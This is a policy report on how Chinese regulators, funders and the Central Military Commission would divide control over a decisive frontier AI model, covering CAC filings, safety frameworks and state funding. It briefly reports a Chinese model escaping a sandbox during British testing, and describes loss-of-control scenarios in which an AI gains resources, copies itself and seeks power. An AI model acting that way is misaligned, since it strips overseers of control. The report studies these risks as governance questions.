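# Civilian Party-State Bodies and the Central Military Commission in the Control of Chinese Frontier AI

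## How are China's Party, government and army related, and what would it mean to hold decisive AI?

Companies build China's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Civilian bodies of the Chinese Communist Party and the government regulate those companies and supply part of their money and computing power. The Party and government together form one system of rule, usually called the Party-state. The armed forces have a separate chain of command, headed by the Central Military Commission (CMC), a small body chaired by Xi Jinping.

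Suppose a company in this system finishes training a model that could decide a contest between states, perhaps by speeding up weapons research by several years. The company's engineers could run it immediately, but someone would have to settle who else may run it, on whose computers and for what purpose. The company has a claim because its staff understand the model better than anyone. The officials who license AI services, the planners who found the chips, and the generals who would want to use the model also have claims.

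Outsiders know little about how Beijing would choose between them. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the bodies that make Chinese AI policy, Sheehan warns that their internal politics and turf wars are very hard to understand from outside and that parts of the guide are informed speculation. But the formal lines of authority are public.

### Three hierarchies

The Party has about 100 million members, but a few small bodies at the top hold most of the power. A Central Committee of a few hundred people formally elects the Politburo, a group of roughly two dozen senior leaders. Within the Politburo, a Standing Committee of seven makes the most important decisions. Xi leads the Party as General Secretary. The Party also has central commissions of senior leaders, which set policy in particular fields, such as cyberspace or science, and rank above the ministries.

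The State Council is China's cabinet. Premier Li Qiang heads it, and its ministries and agencies do the daily work of government. Five bodies on this side matter most for AI:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and data, and has written most of the binding rules on AI.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state planning agency. After ChatGPT appeared, according to Sheehan, the leadership also gave it the job of coordinating AI policy among the ministries, without ever making the role public.
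- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) covers industry and telecommunications, and its subordinate institutes do much of the testing and standard-setting.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles research strategy and major state research projects.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls.

The third hierarchy is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA began as the army of a revolutionary party and remains the Party's army. The CMC is at the top, and political commissars exercise the Party's authority throughout the ranks. Formally, the Party and the state each have a CMC, but the same people normally sit on both, so in practice they are a single body.

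The CMC does not report to the State Council. China's constitution makes the chairman of the state commission responsible to the National People's Congress, the legislature, and gives the premier no place in the chain of command. Unlike the Pentagon, the State Council's Ministry of National Defence commands no troops. It deals mainly with foreign militaries and with liaison between the army and the government. Generals, in turn, have no standing authority over the minister of industry or the head of the CAC. When a regulation has to bind both the ministries and the army, the State Council and the CMC commonly issue it together.

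The same separation appears in AI policy. According to Sheehan, the Chinese delegation to the 2024 US-China dialogue on AI came from the foreign ministry, MOST, the NDRC, the CAC, MIIT and the Party's foreign affairs commission. He lists nobody from the CMC. This is weak evidence about who would command a powerful model, because governments choose diplomats for their ability to talk to foreigners, and Sheehan notes that in China the people with real power often lack the experience or inclination to do so. The list does show which officials ordinarily handle AI. The general data regulations that the civilian bodies enforce also don't cover the PLA.

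Xi heads both the civilian and military lines of authority. He became General Secretary and chairman of the Party's military commission in November 2012, and took over the state commission the following March. The General Secretary usually chairs the military commissions too, but the posts are separate. Deng Xiaoping chaired the CMC for most of the 1980s without ever being General Secretary. Jiang Zemin kept the chair of the Party's commission for almost two years after handing the Party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002. Xi is also president of the People's Republic, an office with much less power than the other two.

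### What "civilian" means here

Here "civilian" means only that a body is outside the armed forces. The word covers Party bodies as well as ministries, and a civilian body in China is not independent of the Party. Sheehan's chart of the AI bureaucracy sorts organisations into government, Party and mixed bodies. Sheehan adds that the Party holds real political power in every case, because each organisation either reports to the Party directly or has a Party committee inside it. The CAC, for example, is a mixed body that issues rules like a government regulator and is also the standing office of one of the Party's central commissions.

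A dispute between the CAC and the CMC over an AI model would be between two arms of the same Party, unlike a dispute between an elected government and its generals. The two sides would differ in their chains of command, the professional habits of their people and what they would want the model for.

The Party also has power over private companies. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, when the authorities suspended the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group at the last minute and fined the e-commerce group Alibaba $2.8 billion. State entities also took board seats at some companies. The pressure eased after ChatGPT's debut in late 2022 persuaded China's leaders that the country's own developers had fallen behind. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which China's leaders tighten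 control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak.

If the cycle holds, policy would tighten when a decisive model arrived, and a company that had been fairly free while catching up could lose that freedom just as its product became important. Singer and Sheehan are more cautious about the near future. Technological confidence and the state of the economy had previously pushed policy in the same direction, but since the success of the developer DeepSeek in early 2025, confidence has risen while the economy has stayed weak.

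### Frontier models and the companies that build them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2024 is an ordinary one now. A trained model consists of weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models.

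Weights are much easier to move than compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). At one byte each, they would take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Running the model at any useful scale takes racks of machines in a data centre.

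Some developers keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, as the leading American companies do with their best models. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents K3.1 Pro as the company's most capable open-weight model. Companies and governments can adapt such a model and run it on their own systems, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) explained when Moonshot announced the earlier Kimi K3.

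Strategically decisive AI, a more speculative idea, means AI that would give whoever directs it a lasting advantage over rival states or domestic rivals. Nobody has publicly shown such a system, and it may be that no single model can confer a lasting advantage. In a one-party state, an advantage over domestic rivals matters as much as one over other states. A leader might value a system that exposes plots and predicts unrest even if it didn't change the balance of power with the United States.

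Companies build China's leading AI models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names more than a dozen with their own model families. The three best known abroad, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are fairly small. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, was spun off from Tsinghua University. Others, such as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and TikTok's owner ByteDance, are much larger. Companies from unexpected industries also keep entering the field. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026, and by the end of that month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, an AI model marketplace.

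Gul contrasts China's many AI companies with the United States, where the frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and considers the dispersal a national strength because one company's failure would not remove China from the race. The same dispersal would make a decisive model harder for anyone in Beijing to control, because there is no single laboratory to watch or take over, and whichever company built one first would probably have several domestic rivals close behind.

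How far these companies trail the Americans depends on the measure. Most estimates that count in months fall between four and nine:

- Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025. The gap was never shorter than four months and at its widest was 14.
- CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.
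- Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at cyber skills. Its results, which Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports, had DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 level with closed models from four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured six to ten months through most of 2025.
- Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave a figure of up to nine months in late November, and blamed American export controls and the crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

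Other measures make the gap look smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. That month Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on the website of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester (*Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In July, Axios reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models then on sale from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). But a joint government test of the same model (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found it well below the leading American models in cyber capability. The government test is more relevant to a contest between states, because skill at designing web pages would do little to decide who wins. A small percentage difference in benchmark scores can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks.

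The gap may be widening again. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites anonymous people familiar with the companies, who said Z.ai had missed the November date for its next flagship model, which could slip into 2027. Better American safeguards against distillation contributed to the delay.

Chinese developers are about half a year behind, so an American company would probably reach a decisive system first, if such a system is possible. Control of Chinese AI matters too, because one good idea or one theft of model weights could close a six-month gap, and a model that came second in the world could still be decisive inside China.

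### Five powers over a model

A frontier model needs engineers, electricity and permission as well as an owner, and different organisations can supply each. This report therefore divides "holding" an AI system into five powers: building the system, supplying its money and compute, permitting its release, keeping its weights and ordering its use. Chinese law does not use this division, and Chinese officials may well divide the matter differently.

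Take an imaginary model from a private company in Shenzhen, and suppose that a different body has each power over it.

| Power | What it consists of | Who has it in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Training the model, repairing it and developing its successor | The company |
| Supplying money and compute | Paying for the work and allotting chips and data centres | The NDRC |
| Permitting release | Deciding whether the model may go to the public | The CAC |
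| Keeping the weights | Guarding the files and controlling who may copy them | A national laboratory under MOST |
| Ordering use | Telling the operators what the model is to do | The CMC |

If a crisis broke out and the CMC ordered an operation that depended on the model, the order would go to a laboratory on the State Council's side, whose director has no military superior. The laboratory has the weights but runs them in data centres that the NDRC allots. If the model behaved oddly under the new task, probably only the company's engineers would know why. The CMC would therefore need the cooperation of two civilian bodies and a private firm, none of which reports to it. If any of them hesitated, the CMC would have to go to the Party leaders who have authority over both the civilian and military sides.

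In the example, the CAC can keep the model from the public by refusing permission to release it. That is a great deal of power over an ordinary commercial product, but refusal does not stop the laboratory from running the model privately or the army from using it. A body can therefore be the most visible authority over Chinese AI and still have little control over a system that nobody intends to release.

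Some of these divisions already appear with real models. According to EconoTimes, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and posted the weights on 4 November. During those twelve days, outsiders could use the model only through Moonshot's own services, and the company could in principle have cut off any user. Since 4 November, anyone with the hardware, including the PLA, has been able to run it without asking Moonshot or any ministry, and nobody can recall the copies. An authority that wanted to keep the weights of a decisive model from spreading would therefore have to act before they were published. Because companies tend to publish within weeks, it would need to recognise quickly that the model was decisive and step in.

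Part of the second power lies outside China. Moonshot relies on computing power overseas, and a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies to access large amounts of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. According to The Business Times' sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses that access, which no commission in Beijing can restore. A Chinese authority that wanted firm control of a decisive model would want it on machines inside the country. This is one reason Meituan's use of Chinese chips matters beyond food delivery.

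The power to build new models is the hardest to seize because much of it depends on what engineers know. An army unit could take the weights of a finished model in an afternoon, but the engineers who know how to make the next one might work badly under guard or leave, while engineers at other companies would continue their work. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, so a body that took its weights but lost its engineers could have an outdated model within a year.

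## Who sets the rules for Chinese frontier AI?

The CAC writes most of the binding rules, and a company needs its approval before opening a chatbot to the public in China. MIIT and the police help write and enforce them. The CAC was already censoring the internet when it began regulating AI, and its requirements still suit a consumer chatbot better than a model that could break into a power grid. They also apply only at launch, so a developer can finish a very capable model and use it in-house without filing anything.

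### From finished model to public chatbot

The main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, would have made developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and outputs, which no developer can do. Singer and Sheehan describe unusual resistance to it. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while the search company Baidu, which had just opened its Ernie Bot to invited users, lobbied quietly. The final text adopted many of the suggestions. The NDRC signed it second, after the CAC and before five other bodies. In China, the order of signatures is one measure of an agency's influence.

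Suppose the imaginary Shenzhen company from the previous section wants to turn its finished model into a public chatbot. Article 17 of the Measures covers any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes a chatbot that will discuss almost anything. The company must therefore carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call the result a "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*. The company files the algorithm with the central CAC, in a registry that grew out of the CAC's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and separately files the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office in Guangdong.

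For the second filing, the company submits its security assessment, along with material such as its blocked keyword list and test questions. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, sets the tests and works closely with the CAC. TC260's 2024 document on basic security requirements for generative AI lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, and sets minimum sample sizes and pass marks.

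| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The check in the last row prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to talk about China at all. None of the four checks measures whether the model can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software.

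Officials then examine the product themselves. According to Singer and Sheehan, specialised CAC teams have audited models, focusing strongly on how they answer politically sensitive questions. The procedure works much like a licence because the company has to wait for the result, although the Chinese term for filing, *bei'an*, ordinarily means putting something on record. gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Beijing officials put the average wait in their city at two months, shorter than before they began coaching applicants one by one.

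After approval, the company must show users the model's name and filing number. Another firm that builds an app on the approved model completes a simpler registration with its local CAC office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

The list has grown quickly. Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported 346 services at the end of March 2025, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 at the end of that year. Another 497 were added in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Only a dozen or two Chinese companies build leading models of their own, so most of these filings must be for products far from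 the frontier.

The regulator continues to oversee providers after approval. Under the Interim Measures, officials may inspect a provider and require it to explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how the algorithm works. A provider that finds its chatbot producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter. In the first phase of a 2026 clean-up campaign, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is several times the number of services and apps on the CAC's lists, so many companies presumably skip the approval procedure.

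During 2026 the Ministry of Public Security also had its local cyber units check AI models and services that had already filed or registered. Its findings, published on 6 December, appear in National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The ministry described filing as an entry procedure, not proof of safety. It found that most operators still put their protective effort into making models say fewer wrong things, and had no verifiable control over how outputs and data were passed on and used. Some had bought security equipment and never used it. Companies had prepared for the test they faced, which was mostly about speech. The police have their own reasons to stress the need for inspections, but this account of the licensing system's weakness still comes from a Chinese ministry.

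### Models that nobody launches

The Interim Measures do not apply to a company, university or laboratory that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Hogue-Spears writes in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* that the measures regulate the service and not the model. The Shenzhen company would need no filing number to train its model, use it to work on a successor, and keep both off the market for a year.

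The CAC probably has limited knowledge of such a model. Earlier filings would give it a fair idea of the company's data and methods, but not of what the new model can do. The Measures do not require a developer to announce a training run or report an alarming result from its own tests. The CAC can ask informally, and a company that will need approval for its next product would find it awkward to refuse.

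Other parts of the state may know more than the CAC. According to Hogue-Spears, MOFCOM talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer of 2026 about restricting overseas access, including to models they had not yet released. Sheehan writes that the Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. There is no public account of how much either ministry tells the CAC. The CAC would see even less of the PLA's own models, since civilian rules of this kind generally do not cover the armed forces.

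Open-weight models complicate regulation because a company can release one without running a chatbot itself. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got around the limits of a sandbox, a closed test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, a month after Moonshot released the model. The public warning came from a foreign government after the release, though a Chinese agency may have seen similar behaviour earlier and not disclosed it.

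### From political content to loss of control

For most of the past five years, the CAC worried mostly about what it calls "content security", the political risk of what algorithms show and models write. According to Sheehan, in roughly the last two years the CAC and its subordinate bodies have also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyber-attacks and the risks of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision).

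The clearest record of the change is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and recommended precautions that TC260 has issued every September since 2024. The first edition already described a loss of control in which a future AI obtains resources, copies itself and seeks power. TC260 published version 2.0 in 2025 with CNCERT, the national centre that coordinates responses to cyber incidents, which also comes under the CAC. The Straits Times notes that this edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in an AI's intelligence and made "preventing loss of control" part of a governing principle. According to Hogue-Spears, version 2.0 also grades systems by how intelligent they are and how widely people use them, and recommends circuit breakers that humans can trip.

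Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes version 2.0 of the framework as a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life cycle. This change matters more for unreleased models than the dramatic scenarios do, because a system's life cycle begins well before launch.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September. In the preface, the committee writes that AI has sharply increased the automation and scale of cyber-attacks, and that models are beginning to improve themselves. It calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction could escape human prediction and control. The document includes guidelines for model research and development, a section on supervised sandboxes and a long appendix on agents.

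China's regulators have recognized the dangers that a decisive model might pose, but they have been slower to require anyone to address them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) stresses that version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework does not bind companies, though it may preview future standards and possibly regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents this as a deliberate approach in which the CAC, since its rules on generative AI, has not hurried to issue new binding law and has kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

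Although the framework is non-binding, it can still influence Chinese companies, which have good reason to care about a regulator's opinion of them. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, called version 3.0 a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, in an interview republished as Huaqiao Wang's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). But the framework would be a weak basis for a formal order to block a model's launch because of its hacking skills.

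WG9, TC260's AI safety working group, is responsible for turning these ideas into technical standards. Sheehan expects it to become a key part of how the Party-state understands and handles frontier risks. The group met in July 2026 at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, to work on national standards and industry-specific safety norms. Meiri Xinwen Zhaibian (2026) reported in *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* that standards in six areas would soon go out for public comment. Much of the group's broad agenda concerns ordinary uses of AI. A TC260 guide from September 2025 covers how organisations should classify and respond to AI security incidents, but it does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

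Parliament has moved cautiously as well. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, put AI into that law for the first time. Concordia AI reads the new clause as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for developers. The amendment also fits Beijing's habit of adding AI provisions to existing laws while postponing a general AI law. That general law may be getting closer. Merits & Tree's digest for July 2026 reports that the NDRC promised to speed up the legislation, and a senior foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was accelerating its research into the subject.

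In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and leave final decisions with the user. A binding regulation on AI companions took effect in July. It requires parental consent for children under 14 and bans virtual partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Both go beyond political censorship, but neither requires developers to show, before release, that a frontier model cannot help build a weapon or carry out a cyber-attack.

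Beijing appears to have published no requirement for compulsory safety tests by early December 2026. Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, according to The Straits Times. A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI calls for tests of extreme risks before release, and GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* finds that TC260's standards are heading in the same direction. In November officials described plans for safety standards covering development through deployment, but the press reports summarised in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) give no timetable. The United States has no compulsory test either. Its executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers may give federal agencies up to 30 days of early access.

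### Who could do the testing?

If China did require such tests, much of the technical work would probably fall to bodies under MIIT, which already test and certify products. The ministry also co-signs the CAC's AI regulations. In August 2026, Xin Guobin, a vice minister, put the number of key AI standards at nearly 200 (Yan, 2026, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*).

The most important of these organisations for AI is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), MIIT's research academy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names it among several Chinese institutes that already evaluate models. Between them, these institutes test for content that could harm China's image and for catastrophic risks, such as whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals.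 The quality of this work is sometimes hard to judge from outside.

In July 2026 Chinese authorities began building a shared safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a state-led effort to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Securities Times' *大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动* links the project to content safety, value alignment and robustness. A common benchmark would make models easier to compare, but these topics relate more clearly to a product's everyday reliability than to its usefulness in war.

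MIIT also leads on ethics review. MOST led the first push for compulsory reviews in sensitive fields of science, but according to Sheehan, MIIT took the lead when the AI requirement became a final regulation in 2025. The reviews cover research and development, so they could reach a model before any product exists, much earlier than the CAC's filing does. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* says the covered activities include developing models able to mobilise the public and developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings where safety or health is at stake.

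On paper, ethics review gives someone outside the development team a way to learn about an unreleased model, but its practical value is doubtful. China's general rules on science ethics leave the first review to a committee inside the institution doing the research, and bring in outside experts for activities on a special list. A general-purpose model might fall outside the category for autonomous systems because its developers have no particular dangerous setting in mind. An ethics committee is also poorly placed to measure a model's hacking ability. In August 2026 Xin said that several cities were being organised to carry out AI ethics reviews, which suggests that the system is still being built.

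The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in Paris in February 2025, is the body foreigners usually identify as China's equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute. Singer and colleagues found that it was a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, that served mainly to represent China abroad and did not itself test frontier models. Another member, an industrial research centre under MIIT, also provides testing services to the military industry.

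The association took this form after a contest inside the bureaucracy. Sheehan heard that agencies competed in 2024 over which would own a safety institute, and that the resulting network sits informally under the NDRC. He cannot tell whether it has any power beyond its members' own. An order to test frontier models would probably restart the contest, with more for the winning agency to gain.

### Could Beijing extend the filing system?

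Hogue-Spears thinks China could bring dangerous models under control largely through its existing regulatory system. The CAC already makes companies submit evidence before a launch, so it could add hacking and autonomous abilities to what they must disclose. It could also require a new review when a developer retrains a model or connects it to new tools, and set conditions on who may use it. Hogue-Spears argues that these changes would require standards defining what triggers a review and what evidence a company must submit, but no new legal theory.

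The CAC has made this kind of extension before. It built its algorithm registry for recommendation systems, then adapted it to chatbots within about a year, when ChatGPT made regulating them urgent. Singer and Sheehan point out that officials learned from the earlier rules, even though some were vague, what information to ask for and what companies could technically do. Regulators can also move quickly for a favoured product. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect.

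The CAC's experience, however, is mostly in censorship. Sheehan calls it a Party-centred body focused on content and ideology. Checking a chatbot's politics is laborious but fairly simple, because an examiner asks a fixed set of questions and counts the bad answers. Testing whether a model can break into a defended network takes specialists who can draw out its best performance, often over long runs with other software attached. If they do it badly, a dangerous model looks harmless. The police findings of December 2026 give this objection some support, since three years of filing had left most operators good at restraining speech but weak on security.

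The objection is better evidence that the CAC would need help than that it would fail. The CAC already relies on TC260 for standards and could send difficult models to CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its superiors could settle a dispute over the work if they cared enough, and the CAC can reach them fairly directly because it also serves as the office of a Party commission. A written testing requirement seems likely within months of a frightening incident, though competent testing would take longer.

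A more serious difficulty is that the Interim Measures apply only when a company serves the public. Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to begin with controlled trials among government agencies and trusted institutions, followed by monitored access and later a weaker consumer version. The trials could therefore fall outside the Measures. New technical standards would not close that gap, so Beijing would have to widen the Measures or use another law, such as the AI law now in preparation.

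Even then, the CAC might never review the strongest model. Hogue-Spears mentions that the government might keep the full system for itself and give the public a reduced version. The CAC would then process the filing for the reduced version, while whoever had the computers and the money decided what happened to the full system.

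## Who pays for frontier AI and its computing power?

Companies and their private investors pay for most of China's frontier AI. The state adds investment funds, research grants and the data centres of its telecom operators. The state's total contribution is hard to calculate, because many official figures are planned amounts and some include the same money twice. State investors also have small stakes in most of the leading private developers. Beijing has more leverage through computing power than through funding, since it owns the telecom operators and can approve or refuse imports of foreign chips.

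### The state's investment funds

The largest pool of state money is for chips. The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, began backing Chinese chipmakers in 2014. Its third phase, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), roughly as much as the first two combined. The Ministry of Finance is the largest shareholder, according to Fortune (2024). TrendForce lists the investment arm of China Development Bank and several big state banks among the 19 shareholders.

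A separate National AI Industry Investment Fund followed in January 2025, days after Washington tightened its chip export controls again. It has 60.06 billion yuan and a life of 13 years. MIIT and the Ministry of Finance guided its creation, and the state-backed company Guozhi Investment manages it, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (zhangxinyue, 2025) identifies the Big Fund's third phase as the only limited partner (an investor that puts in money and leaves the management to others), contributing 60 billion yuan, almost all of the new fund's money. Adding the two funds together would therefore count that 60 billion yuan twice.

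The AI fund may invest in anything from computing power to applications. When MIIT presented it in 2025, the official in charge singled out embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines. Two of its investments became public in autumn 2026:

- It joined a 1.4 billion yuan deal with Kling AI, the video-generation unit of the short-video company Kuaishou, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026).
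- It led a round of nearly $400 million in Neolix, which makes driverless delivery vehicles, according to 界面's *新石器完成近4亿美元融资，国家人工智能产业投资基金领投* (2026).

Neither company is known for general-purpose models. On 19 October an MIIT official told a press conference that the fund had already backed "a batch of quality projects", but named no recipients or amounts, as 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) notes. The public therefore can't tell how much of the 60 billion yuan the fund has spent.

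Local governments have announced funds of their own.

| Fund | Date | Announced size | Who provides the money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Ministry of Finance, state banks and other state investors | Chips |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60.06 billion yuan | Almost entirely the Big Fund | The whole AI supply chain |
| Beijing | February 2025 | 100 billion yuan over 15 years | City-backed | AI and robotics |
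| Shenzhen | February 2025 | 10 billion yuan | City-backed | AI and robotics |
| Shanghai, third batch of sub-funds | January 2026 | 22.89 billion yuan | 4.71 billion from city funds, the rest from other investors | Chips, biomedicine and AI |

Shanghai's headline figure overstates how much of the city's own money has gone into AI. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) describes funds of funds, which invest in other funds and so attract outside money. The city's share is about a fifth of the total, and only six of the 17 sub-funds are for AI. The 4.71 billion yuan was also only planned when the city announced it.

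### Research grants and state institutes

MOST funds research more than companies' growth. It is a key funder of major national projects, according to Sheehan. One national programme, on next-generation AI, opened its first round of 2026 applications in June. Its project leaders need a doctorate or a senior professional title, according to NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), a rule that suits universities and research institutes.

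The ministry also supports whole institutes. In 2020 it joined the education ministry and Beijing's city government in backing the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. BIGAI pursues artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Its researchers want AI to learn by acting in real or simulated surroundings, a different approach from the large language models of DeepSeek or Moonshot.

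Song-Chun Zhu, BIGAI's founding director, is also chief scientist of an institute in Wuhan that is building a "large-scale social simulator". *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reports that the simulator combines data on individuals, groups and public services to give officials early warning of trouble. Zhu has mentioned monitoring population flow as one use. Most of what outsiders know about the simulator comes from its developers. Officials could direct a state-funded institute like this one without negotiating with private owners, but companies still build China's strongest general-purpose models.

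### What the companies raise and spend

DeepSeek raised around 50 billion yuan in June 2026, its first money from outside investors. Its second round, in the autumn, reportedly raised about 105.5 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). The second round was about 1.75 times the total capital of the national AI fund, which has to last until 2038.

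The big internet companies can pay for much of their AI from the profits of their other businesses. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud and AI infrastructure, more than the third phase of the Big Fund. That figure was a plan, and much of the equipment serves Alibaba's cloud customers, but a company this large does not need a state fund to train a model.

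Some of the money in private funding rounds comes from the state. In July 2026 a technology fund linked to China's national social security fund became a shareholder in Moonshot, according to Bianews' *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026), which cites company registration records. State investors have good commercial reasons to want a stake in a fast-growing AI company, so such a purchase is weak evidence that the state plans to control the company.

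### Planning the computing network

The NDRC's work on AI began with data centres, before it took on coordinating AI policy. Its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" project, started in 2022, encourages data centres to locate inland, where land and electricity are cheaper. Data from the crowded coast travels to one of several national hubs for storage and processing, and the results travel back. This suits training, which can run for weeks with nobody waiting for an answer, but chatbots need machines closer to their users to reply quickly. The project has since grown into a national integrated computing network, intended to let centres in different places share work.

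The NDRC also leads implementation of AI+, an August 2025 State Council plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, and aims for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70 percent by 2027. It covers science, industry, consumer products and public administration. Most of the measures concern putting models to use, although the plan also calls for large models for scientific research and the Jamestown Foundation reads it as a commitment to AGI. The measures give the NDRC extensive dealings with hospitals, factories and provincial governments, but little control over any developer's model weights.

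The National Data Administration, which Beijing created in 2023 to get more economic use out of data, is under the NDRC. It took over some of the CAC's authority over data. Sheehan notes that the CAC had concentrated on regulating data, and that the new agency's first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a political compromise.

China also set up a state company, China National Data Group, in October 2026. China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026) lists its founding investors as the State Council, the authorities of the Xiong'an New Area near Beijing, the three big telecom operators and the two national power grid companies. The chairman used to run China Unicom, one of the operators, and the general manager was a deputy head of the National Data Administration. The group's stated work is developing data resources and data infrastructure. It is too new to have shown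 whether it will run large AI clusters, but its founders control much of what such clusters would need, including electricity, networks and data centres.

### Who owns the machines?

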